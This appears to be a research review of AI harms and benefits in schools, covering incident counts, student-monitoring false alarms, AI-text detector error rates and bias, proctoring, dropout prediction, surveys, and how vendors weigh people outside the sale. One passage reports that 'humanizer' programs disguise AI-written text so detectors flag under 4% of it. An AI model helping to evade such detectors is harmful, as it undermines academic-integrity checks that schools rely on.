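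The language models may have contributed. News reports often leave out who used a system, and a model that guessed "the user" whenever a report was vague would produce a large, false majority. More recent evidence on this kind of classification is fairly reassuring. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used two Claude models and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The main model scored 0.92 against a human coder across all labels. The two models agreed less about who suffered the harm (0.76 to 0.83) than about what kind of harm it was (0.88 to 0.90), so identifying victims seems harder. But these models are much newer than any that Velázquez and colleagues could have used, and two models can agree perfectly while applying a definition that Li and colleagues would reject. Recoding the 639 incidents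 by hand under both definitions would show how much each explanation matters, and would take a few weeks.

Li and colleagues mention a second apparent conflict, between two findings that can both be true of the same data. Velázquez and colleagues found that most harms were not malicious, while malicious use was the most common single cause in the generative-AI incidents. It accounted for 198 of the 499 incidents, which made it the largest category but still a minority.

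### Larger counts since then

Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. About two-thirds come from an OECD monitor that groups news stories automatically. Li and colleagues had left that source out because nobody reviews its entries by hand, but Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to screen its reports for actual harm. Malicious use and misuse account for 43% of the total, close to the 40% among the generative-AI incidents. Although the sample is eighteen times as large, it doesn't settle the dispute, because they recorded whether each incident harmed an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but not whether the victims were users.

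It does offer evidence on whether companies keep track of harm to other people. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with the company's filings from before and after. In half of them, the company did not mention that type of risk either before or after the incident.

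| Incidents in which the harm fell on | Share whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Groups | 53% |
| Society | 78% |

This is roughly what one would expect if companies pay attention to other people's losses when those people can sue or leave. A motorist's family can sue Tesla, which had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, but no particular person can sue over a polluted supply of news. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures, not costs, so they can't tell whether the undisclosed incidents cost the companies nothing or the companies didn't report the cost. The undisclosed share has also fallen quickly, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms that affect whole groups, such as discriminatory or toxic output, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. Companies evidently can disclose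 harm to outsiders in their filings, though often in a general sentence that would fit any firm.

Growth in these databases does not necessarily mean that harm is growing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes separating three possible causes of a rising count: more harmful systems, wider use and more media interest. Better forms could supply the missing information about users. A draft incident report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has a required field for the affected parties, with "users" and "non-users" as its examples. A box for people who had to use the system would also help, since existing counts differ in how they classify these captive users.

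### Whom experts consider most vulnerable

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts instead of counting incidents. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 types of risk, including how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

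Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because others bear the consequences. The mismatch alone doesn't show that anyone is being careless. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers who design the plane, and we still want the engineers to be responsible for the plane's safety.

The ratings are experts' forecasts for the five years up to 2030, not measurements of harm that has occurred. Many concern dangers on an enormous scale. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if organisations and governments took no further precautions. An expert thinking about AI-designed weapons will naturally rate the public as vulnerable, but that rating is little evidence about a student whose essay is misread. Users and the public also ranked together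 as the most vulnerable, so the ratings don't support either side in the disagreement over which of the two AI harms more often.

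## Measured errors, outcomes and opinions in schools

To know how likely software is to misread her, a student needs an error rate, which incident counts and expert ratings can't provide. When the danger is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the error rate is low. In the invented district, the software correctly flags 18 students a year and wrongly flags about 200, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

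### Rare dangers and false alarms

Let *p* be the share of students who are in danger, *s* the share of those students whom the software finds, and *f* the share of all other students whom it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is then

*sp / (sp + f(1 − p))*

In the district, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, which gives 0.083. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as 99% accurate, because it is right about 19,798 of the 20,000 students. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 19,980 of them, or 99.9%. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure when the danger is rare, so a district should ask a vendor for both error rates.

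The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, *f*. If *f* rose to 5% and nothing else changed, fewer than 2% of flags would be right. If it were 0.1%, 47% would be right. For half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one student in 1,100.

A better product might do that. With its current product, the district can only move the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alert, and moving it changes both kinds of error. The table assumes that scores for students in danger and for everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real scores.

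| Setting | False-alarm rate | In danger and found | In danger and missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 3% | 19 | 1 | 600 | 3% |
| Original | 1% | 18 | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| Strict | 0.1% | 14 | 6 | 20 | 41% |

Switching from the original setting to the sensitive one finds one more student in danger but raises false alarms about 400 more students. Administrators have one fewer missed student to answer for and about 67 more hours of alerts to read. The strict setting raises false alarms about 180 fewer students but misses four more who are in danger.

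Human review can make an alert more likely to be worth following up without changing the threshold that triggers it. In Lawrence, which had such a review, about a third of the alerts were worth following up.

### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used one regularly. Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector can't show a copied source, so a student whose essay it wrongly flags has nothing concrete to rebut.

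*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that detectors are unfair. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the others. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict the next word. People with a small English vocabulary write more predictable sentences, and so do language models. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the false-alarm rate fell to 12%.

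The 61% figure describes seven early detectors, but people still quote it as if it described current products. The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in who wrote them.

The leading commercial detectors have done far better in recent tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 passages of news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés that people wrote before 2020. They tuned each detector's threshold for each genre on the same passages they then used to test it, so a school using one standard setting should expect somewhat worse results. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026, at their default settings, on 495 passages by 99 well-known authors. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used essays by applicants to an American master's programme in public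 policy, which are closer to schoolwork. Those who applied before ChatGPT was available almost certainly wrote their own essays, so any flag on them was a mistake.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers.

| Test | Human writing | Detector | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | TOEFL essays | Seven early detectors | 61% on average |
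| Jabarian and Imas | Six everyday genres | Pangram | 0–0.8%, depending on genre |
| | | GPTZero | 0–2.4% |
| | | OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% |
| | | RoBERTa (free) | 31–78% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction, science | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% |
| | | Originality.ai | 4% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| | | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Park and colleagues | Non-native manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 13 free detectors | 0–100% |

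Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The evidence is a little weaker than that because each author supplied five passages, so the passages are not fully independent. At a rate of 0.6%, a district that checked 20,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 120.

Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones. This may not hold for most students who are still learning English, because applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write it better. The low false-alarm rates also count only outright verdicts of "AI", and for GPTZero only high-confidence ones. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts, the false-alarm rate per essay rose about tenfold. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of cheating therefore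 exposes students to a much higher risk of false accusation than the low rates suggest.

#### Essays by school students

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests on schoolwork, which ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag students who were learning English, but the effect was meaningful for only four. Most were less likely to flag poorer students. Race mattered little overall, although the detectors flagged non-White English learners more than White ones.

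*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) also tested free detectors on school essays. It reported a larger gap for one of them, Desklib, which scored English learners and other students almost identically in Stowe and colleagues' test. The paper says its figures come from human writing alone, but some of them could not, so it is hard to tell what they measure. Stowe and colleagues' result seems safer to rely on. But their 16 detectors did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so these tests ran only free detectors on school essays, and ran the best commercial detectors on adults' writing. A district about to buy a commercial detector needs to know how it performs on school essays, and could find out by running it on essays its own students wrote before 2022.

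Park and colleagues compared manuscripts before and after professional editors corrected the English, so the author and content stayed the same. Editing raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. This suggests that detectors may differ in which writers they wrongly flag, so switching detectors can move the risk of a false alarm from one group of writers to another.

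Autistic writers have reported that people often mistake their writing for AI writing. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of those from autism forums and 1.5% of those from general forums. The difference of four flags per thousand posts slightly supports the writers' reports, but it is little evidence about current detectors.

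#### When the flag is probably right

Because cheating with AI is not rare, an AI detector's flags can be mostly correct, unlike those of the invented school scanner. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants in Isley and colleagues' data, although the programme banned AI. If it still wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest applicants, at most about one flagged applicant in 70 was innocent, compared with 11 in 12 for the invented scanner. An honest applicant's risk of being flagged is 0.8% however many others cheat, but the committee is much less likely to believe her when nearly everyone else flagged is guilty.

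Dropping AI detectors would not necessarily protect students. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When an officer leaned towards "AI", GPTZero's result differed about a third of the time. Officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In a test by Stowe and colleagues, experts were right between 45% and 53% of the time, no better than chance. A teacher's hunch can be less accurate than good software, and it gives the student no score to challenge.

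Help with wording is harder to deal with than outright cheating. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, none of which the detectors Pangram or GPTZero flagged. After Google's Gemini had polished the prose, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The researchers also ran AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and each detector flagged fewer than 4%. On these figures, a student who has AI polish her own work is more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then disguises it. The researchers asked Gemini for more than corrected grammar, so the figures probably overstate the risk to a student who wants only that.

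Whether those flags are errors depends on the school's rules about AI help. Hao (2026) concedes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that no generally applicable method reliably identifies text that mixes human and AI writing, so the detectors can't settle the question. Hao works for ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, and is more hopeful about supervised exams, where software can also record a student's typing.

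Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a cap on false alarms, such as 0.5%, and then see how much AI writing each detector still catches. In their test, only Pangram met that cap without catching much less AI writing. The cap resembles the limit on harm that Abbas and colleagues propose for AI operators, and it puts the risk to honest students first.

### Exam proctoring

Proctoring software monitors students who take exams on their own computers. According to *Watching the watchers* (2022), it usually blocks the internet, listens for conversation, and uses facial recognition to check that the right person stays in front of the camera and does not look away. A student who needs the course credit has to use it.

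Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) made the main measurement of unequal flagging, using the software's output for 357 students in four university courses. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that the software was significantly more likely to flag women with darker skin for review than men or lighter-skinned women. A flag only prompts the instructor to look at the recording, so this is a difference in suspicion, not punishment. The group of darker-skinned women must also have been fairly small, since the study covered only 357 students.

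*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) cites other academic work with the same finding about skin colour, and reports of Black and Afro-Latina students who shone bright lights on their faces so that the software would detect them. It also says that the software can flag disabled students for repetitive movements, and that one student was thrown out of a test for using a magnifier. These accounts show how the errors happen but not how often. Someone should repeat the 2022 measurement with current software, since vendors have had four years to improve their face detection.

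The software may also miss students who cheat. In an experiment by Bergmans and colleagues (2021), which *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* mentions, it flagged none of the six students whom the researchers had asked to cheat. The sample was tiny, and the experiment could not measure whether a camera discourages cheating, which would benefit honest students even if the software never caught anyone.

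### Dropout prediction

A dropout predictor is meant to get students help, so a false alarm may do a student no harm, though it could lower her teachers' expectations. It matters more whether a correct flag helps the student. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using nearly a decade of data from a system that schools across Wisconsin use.

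The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To find out whether the ranking helped, the researchers compared students just above the cutoff for a higher-risk label with students just below it, since the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. The label may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no effect. Predicting which students are at risk doesn't provide them with extra help, such as tutoring, and teachers may already know which of their students are failing.

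Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as efficiently without individual scores, by using only information about schools and districts. High-risk students are concentrated in struggling schools and districts, so extra money for those places reaches most of them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt reach a similar result in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024). In their mathematical model, individual predictions do better than targeting whole places only if differences between places are small and there is plenty of money for help. Wisconsin's schools are very unequal, and few school systems have plenty of money. Funding whole schools also avoids labelling individual children.

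### Evidence of benefit

The strongest evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from a randomised trial. In *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (2024), the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, reported on 259 science teachers in 68 schools. Those who used ChatGPT with a short guide spent 31% less time preparing lessons for the classes in the trial, a modest saving of about 25 minutes a week. Reviewers who did not know which lessons had involved ChatGPT saw no difference in quality.

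Teachers report wider benefits. *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* (Vilcarino and Langreo, 2025) describes a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, in which 69% of teachers said AI had improved their teaching and 55% said it had given them more time to interact directly with students. But 71% said that students' use of AI had given them the extra work of figuring out whether a student's writing was their own. Nobody timed these teachers, so the survey can't show whether they saved time overall.

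Some purchases save no time. A high school district in Salinas, California, spent $107,350 on a pilot of CoGrader, an AI grading tool. According to the California Federation of Teachers (CFT) report *Keeping classrooms human-centered* (2026), teachers found its scores less accurate than their own, some declined to use it, and the district did not renew the contract. This is the union's account, and it gives no error rate. Teachers could still grade by hand, though, and their refusal alerted the district to problems with the tool.

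Evidence that AI helps students learn is weaker. A later Education Week article, *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports on a review that found fatal flaws in recent meta-analyses, which had combined many studies and rated AI highly.

For students in danger, the benefit could be far larger, but the evidence is weaker. It is mostly vendors' own counts of lives saved and staff members' recollections, like those from Lawrence. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2023, found only scant evidence of either benefits or risks. The benefit is hard to measure partly because suicides are rare. At the national rate for older teenagers, a district of 20,000 students would have about two a year, so even if the software prevented half of them, the effect would take many years to show up in one district's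 figures. Researchers would need to pool data from many districts and compare those that had bought the software with those that bought it later. Counting suicide attempts as well as deaths would produce an answer sooner.

### What teachers, students and parents say

Between June and August 2025, CDT surveyed nationally representative samples of public-school teachers and parents for grades 6 to 12, and of students in grades 9 to 12. CDT campaigns on civil rights in technology and presented the results as a warning. Half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. Among teachers, 70% worried that AI weakens critical thinking and research skills, and 47% worried that it weakens students' connections with one another, as did 50% of parents.

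The newer poll is CFT's, from May 2026. The union describes it as large and representative of its members, who both use AI and bear its risks. CFT wants laws that limit AI in schools.

| CFT members' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Agree that AI makes it easier for students to cheat | 92% |
| Agree that AI harms students' critical thinking | 87% |
| Disagree that AI helps students learn more effectively | 72% |
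| Say it is important to prepare students to use AI effectively | 75% |
| Are concerned about supervisors using AI to monitor or evaluate them | 69% |
| Agree that AI will replace them at work | 25% |

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which could inflate the 87%. That tendency can't explain the 72%, who had to disagree with a favourable statement. Another 86% said it was important that CFT fight for "guardrails", "including protecting student data privacy and mandating human oversight", but the question combined several aims, so it would be hard to answer no. The most convincing result comes from an open question about the main problems facing education and members' communities. In May 2025 AI was not among the top concerns, and a year later 10% of members named it first, slightly more than named pay and staffing.

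Measurements support the opinions about cheating, since more than half of the master's applicants submitted AI-written work against the rules. Opinions about critical thinking are strong, but the measurements are still too poor to confirm or contradict them. About half of CFT's members never use AI for tasks such as writing grading rubrics or emailing parents, so many of them are judging it mainly by what they see in students' work.

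Figures on false accusations seem to conflict. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment, while the best detectors now wrongly flag fewer than 1% of people. Some of the gap exists because detectors were worse in 2023, and some of the accused students presumably had used AI. A student's risk also grows with each essay she submits. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and she hands in 20, her chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%, assuming the errors are independent.

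In the same survey, twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones reported a false accusation. The software is unlikely to be the main cause, because Stowe and colleagues found that race had little effect on most detectors. They also found no significant racial bias in their human experts, but those experts judged only the essays, whereas a teacher also knows who wrote them. If the difference arises when teachers decide whom to check or believe, a better detector won't remove it.

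In CDT's survey, most teachers reported more time with students, while half of the students felt less connected to their teachers. Both can be true if teachers spend the extra time with a few students who need it, or if students ask a chatbot questions they used to ask a person.

Even a survey of students can miss the people who bear most of the risk. If the invented district polled 1,000 of its students at random, about ten would have had a false alarm that year, and probably one would have been in real danger. The other 989 could truthfully say the software had never bothered them. To find out what a false alarm is like, the district would have to ask the 200 students who had one, whose names it already has.

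## How vendors and development teams weigh people outside the sale

The vendor could also ask those 200 students, or at least ask the district what happened to them. Outsiders can rarely watch a company decide whom to ask, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who work in or near one. People who agree to an interview about harm or fairness probably care about it more than their average colleague, which would make companies look more considerate than they are. They may also be more frustrated with management, which would make companies look worse.

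### Faults in the output and harm in the classroom

In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) compared the concerns of people who make classroom AI with those of people who work with it. Between November 2023 and February 2024 they interviewed 23 educators, mostly teachers and support staff, and one employee at each of six education-technology providers, three of them non-profits. Each provider had at least 10,000 active student users and was building or already running features based on a large language model. The interviewers asked an open question about concerns before asking about specific harms, so they could tell what people raised unprompted.

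All six providers were working on faults in the model's output, such as toxic or biased text, made-up facts and leaks of personal information, but only two reported any work on cheating. Several providers ran automatic detectors for toxic text or had staff review flagged content, and some let the model write only material that a person would check before students saw it. One said its product would fail if even a single tweet reported something inappropriate it had told a student.

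The educators raised more concerns. They said they spent their own time finding and vetting tools, that companies designed these tools and districts bought them without asking teachers, and that students might turn to a chatbot instead of to one another. Some also expected rich districts to buy good tools that poor ones couldn't afford. The table's last column gives the chance that none of the six providers would raise a concern if each were as likely to raise it as an educator.

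| Concern raised unprompted | Educators (of 23) | Providers (of 6) | Chance of no provider raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students learn less | 15 | 5 | – |
| More work for educators | 17 | 0 | Under 0.1% |
| Less autonomy for educators | 11 | 0 | 2% |
| Harm to students' social development | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Wider inequality between schools | 5 | 0 | 23% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain why no providers mentioned workload, but it could easily explain why none mentioned inequality. The two groups were also asked slightly different questions. Providers talked about their own product, while educators talked about every tool they had used, and vetting tools is a burden only because there are so many.

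Bad answers are the easiest kind of harm for a vendor to find, because the text is on its own system and staff can provoke more of them before launch by typing in awkward questions. A detector can score thousands of answers overnight, and a filter that works for one school works for all of them. Staff can check the fix simply by asking the same questions again.

Extra workload leaves no such trace. If a teacher spends two hours assessing each of 15 tools in a year, she loses 30 hours, but each vendor sees only a two-hour trial, which looks like interest in its product. Someone would have to time teachers at work to measure the loss, and no single vendor could fix it. Researchers would have to follow students for years, and compare them with similar students who hadn't used the tool, to detect harm to social development. Two providers limited their access to student data because they didn't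 want to seem "creepy". That protects students' privacy but makes it harder to discover that a product works badly for some of them.

Monitoring software is a harder case than a tutoring chatbot because the vendor can see an alarm but can't tell whether it is false. Only someone at the school knows that a flagged threat was a line from a play, and the vendor learns this only if that person reports it.

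The providers did care about some effects beyond the product itself, since five of the six brought up whether it helped students learn, but they had no agreed way to measure learning. Two collected general ratings from users, and two others collected more detailed reports from small pilot studies. One also planned to compare students who had the chatbot with students who had an older version without it. Schools are also paying for learning, so we can't tell from the interviews how much the providers were concerned about students and how much they wanted to win the next contract.

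Educators felt most able to deal with the output faults that providers were working on, for example by checking a worksheet before handing it out. Providers may therefore be putting some of their effort where teachers need it least, although teachers may see few toxic answers because the filters work. The six employees interviewed can't represent the whole industry, and 27 of the 29 interviewees were in the United States. Harvey and colleagues interviewed no students or parents, so the worry about students' friendships comes from their teachers.

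### Who takes part in development

Stakeholder involvement means consulting people outside the development team or sharing decisions with them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) investigated whether companies do this for the reasons that public guidance gives. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the UN and Amnesty International, and found that 26 of the organisations wanted involvement to shift some power over decisions towards the people a system affects. They then surveyed 130 practitioners, each about one system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

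Only 11% of the practitioners gave that reason. More wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), make the system easier to use (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). While 32% expected their system to affect people who didn't use it, only 11% had involved such people. And 28% expected it to affect the general public, but only 4% had involved the public.

Those percentages don't show whether the few practitioners who involved outsiders were the ones whose systems affected outsiders. The appendix gives enough detail to work this out.

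| Group | Practitioners who expected to affect it | Of these, how many involved it | Of the others, how many involved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 97 | 60 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| The general public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Kallina and colleagues conclude that developers rarely involve affected groups without commercial importance, even when they expect to affect them. The claim that involvement is rare is well supported, because 36 of the 42 practitioners who expected to affect non-users hadn't involved any. But the numbers are too small to show that expecting an effect makes no difference. The true rate of involving non-users could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points lower to 17 points higher among practitioners who expected to affect them than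 among those who didn't. The answers are also noisy, since eight people said they had involved affected non-users but hadn't listed non-users among the groups they expected to affect.

About two-thirds of the systems were for use inside an organisation, either the practitioner's employer or a customer, so many of the "typical end users" must have been employees who neither chose the system nor paid for it. Developers do consult some people who don't pay, and the sharper divide in these figures is between users and non-users.

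When asked who decides whom to involve, the practitioners most often named the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal team (35%). Far fewer named someone responsible for ethics (14%) or a user researcher (9%). The legal team's influence may sometimes help outsiders. In regulated industries, 17% of practitioners had involved affected non-users, compared with 5% elsewhere. But Kallina and colleagues compared 15 groups this way, so one gap of that size could be chance. Practitioners in regulated industries were also more likely to have involved outside risk assessors (17% compared with 2%), and that gap passed the stricter test.

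Timing limits what the people consulted can change. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late. None had worked out a system's purpose with its users or affected non-users. Nearly all said that their own management or the customer's had set the purpose, and three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. If the vendor in the invented district showed students a prototype of its scanner, the students could improve the wording of the notice about the scanner, but the decision to read their private messages would have been made months earlier.

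Companies may also not want to hear what people say. Eight of the ten interviewees thought involving people could produce results that conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven thought the results could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described finding serious risks to a vulnerable group and getting a reply that was only about bad press. The same person reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Several of the study's most striking quotations come from this one interviewee, so they don't show how common such conflicts are.

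Kallina and colleagues recruited people with an invitation that mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted those who already favoured it. Most of the 130 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research and had no filter for AI practitioners. More than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. Participants may not have known about consultations that happened before they joined a project.

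### Putting privacy off

An education company can know about a risk to students for years and still not deal with it. Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *We'll Fix It Later*, describe how this happens with privacy. They interviewed 12 people in education technology and then audited the privacy policies of 48 platforms. Only some of the 12 worked for vendors. Three worked for American public school districts, one as a teacher, and two were interns at start-ups.

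Teams start by putting privacy off. In all 12 interviews, it came after something else, such as a pilot, new funding or the product's main features, though interviewees rarely described it as unimportant. A former start-up co-founder said that security was to become "a second base layer" once the pilots were running. A product manager said that staff had to make a business case for privacy work by explaining how it would lead to growth, funding or better results for students.

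Passing responsibility to others then makes it look as if the postponed work is being managed. Start-ups stored their data with Amazon or Microsoft and relied on those companies' security. Vendors and schools both pointed to the vendors' policy documents. The former co-founder said that some companies avoid the district's checks by asking a school directly for its data. The school may have nobody who can judge the request. The teacher said that the principal was the "go-to tech guy" at the teacher's school.

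Vendors get a lot of feedback about whether a product is easy to use but very little about privacy, partly because a student whose data leaks may not find out for years, if ever. Without complaints, a team can easily conclude that privacy is not urgent and leave it as the lowest priority until something goes wrong.

The same thing could happen with false alarms, though Nair and Greenstadt didn't study them. Suppose the invented vendor plans to let students contest a flag but postpones the feature until after the pilot and tells the district to handle disputes in the meantime. The vendor sends its feedback form to administrators and asks whether alerts are easy to read. A year later, no student has complained to the vendor because no student has seen the form, and a manager drops the feature for lack of demand.

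Nair and Greenstadt distinguish organisations that lack the staff or money for privacy from those whose product depends on collecting a lot of data. A grant for a security engineer might solve the problem for a small non-profit, but it wouldn't change the incentives of a company that sells personalised lessons built on constant tracking.

For the audit, two coders scored what each platform's policy disclosed.

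| Subject | No disclosure | Vague or partial | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Other companies that receive the data | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Children and consent | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI and automated decisions | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| Accountability and data breaches | 8% | 73% | 19% |

A third of the platforms had no meaningful disclosure about AI, and all of these had visible AI features. American school platforms did better than the others on children's consent, which federal law covers, but had no comparable lead on AI or accountability. This fits the idea that companies put off what they aren't required to do.

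The audit doesn't confirm the cycle, however. A policy can be vague while the practice is careful, or the reverse, and the coders counted only documents within a click or two of the home page. The first author also based the scoring scheme partly on the interview findings, so the audit isn't a fully independent test of them. Large commercial platforms are mostly missing from the interviews. About 100 people were invited, and three who wanted to take part couldn't because of confidentiality or compliance rules.

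### Ethics staff, launches and metrics

Some large technology companies employ ethics staff to raise the interests of people a product might harm. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current and former ethics staff. Coworkers were generally friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help, but what happened next often depended on launch dates and performance targets.

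A product team typically has a few headline numbers to improve, such as revenue or monthly users, and its members' promotions depend on them. Harm to a person who isn't a user doesn't lower any of these numbers unless it causes a scandal, so ethics staff had to translate the harm into business terms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers given tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

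Ethics reviews also tended to come late, when a team had already trained its model and any change would delay the launch. Frequent reorganisations made this worse by breaking up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. An employee who had started one company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle without protection.

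One interviewee's solution was to avoid the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offer to help teams make a better product. If the product scans students' private messages, this can work well for students whose messages it wrongly flags, because reducing mistakes improves the product. But it doesn't help students whose private messages the scanner reads and classifies correctly.

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics team who had never consulted his company's fairness specialists. He said that the company was well managed and that fairness problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised the same company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been right about his own products, but he had little basis for knowing because he had never asked the specialists to check them.

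An earlier study, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020), worked with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies and also found that fairness work was often improvised and driven by a few committed people. The practitioners thought a checklist could give those people some backing if it fitted the way teams already worked. In aviation, pilots had skipped items on checklists that manufacturers wrote without regard to how each airline worked, sometimes with disastrous results.

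For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of them at AI companies, about involving ordinary members of the public. Most had agreed to take part because they knew the subject, but few could describe a participation project they had worked on, and the most common practice was to consult outside experts. Interviewees said that public participation was expensive, that nobody was clearly responsible for it and that it was hard to plan for general-purpose systems, which might affect almost anyone. Some also worried about exploiting the people they consulted. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies probably make little use of public participation, but acknowledged that interviewees may not have known about other projects or felt free to discuss them.

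One of those interviewees recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Kallina and colleagues' interviewee described similar pressure a few years later. Two anecdotes from unnamed companies can't show how common this is, but they are a reason not to accept a record of consultation as proof that anyone listened. The three older studies date from 2023 or before, so they are better evidence of how such pressure works than of what any particular company does now.

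### What teams did when researchers were there

Most of this evidence is about what people say. Ali and colleagues also spent about 40 hours observing, but these were public talks, conferences and webinars, where companies show themselves at their best. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) came closer to watching development work in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies and helped them plan tests to measure a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Seven of the teams completed both 90-minute workshops, which were two to six weeks apart.

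At the end of the first workshop, the researchers encouraged each team to carry on with the plan. At the start of the second, they asked whether anyone had met to discuss it, and no team had. Some teams described other fairness work in progress, and a voluntary exercise for outside researchers is easy to drop in a busy month. The teams reported this themselves, but people have little reason to invent an answer that makes them look idle. It suggests that a team's good intentions in a meeting are a poor predictor of what it does afterward.

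The teams struggled to decide which affected people mattered most for the tests, and Madaio and colleagues found that business pressure led the teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. A team that tests its product on its largest customers' data will find the errors those customers would notice. In the invented district, where students learning English might have ten times the average risk of a false alarm, such a team could fail to test for the worst problem at all.

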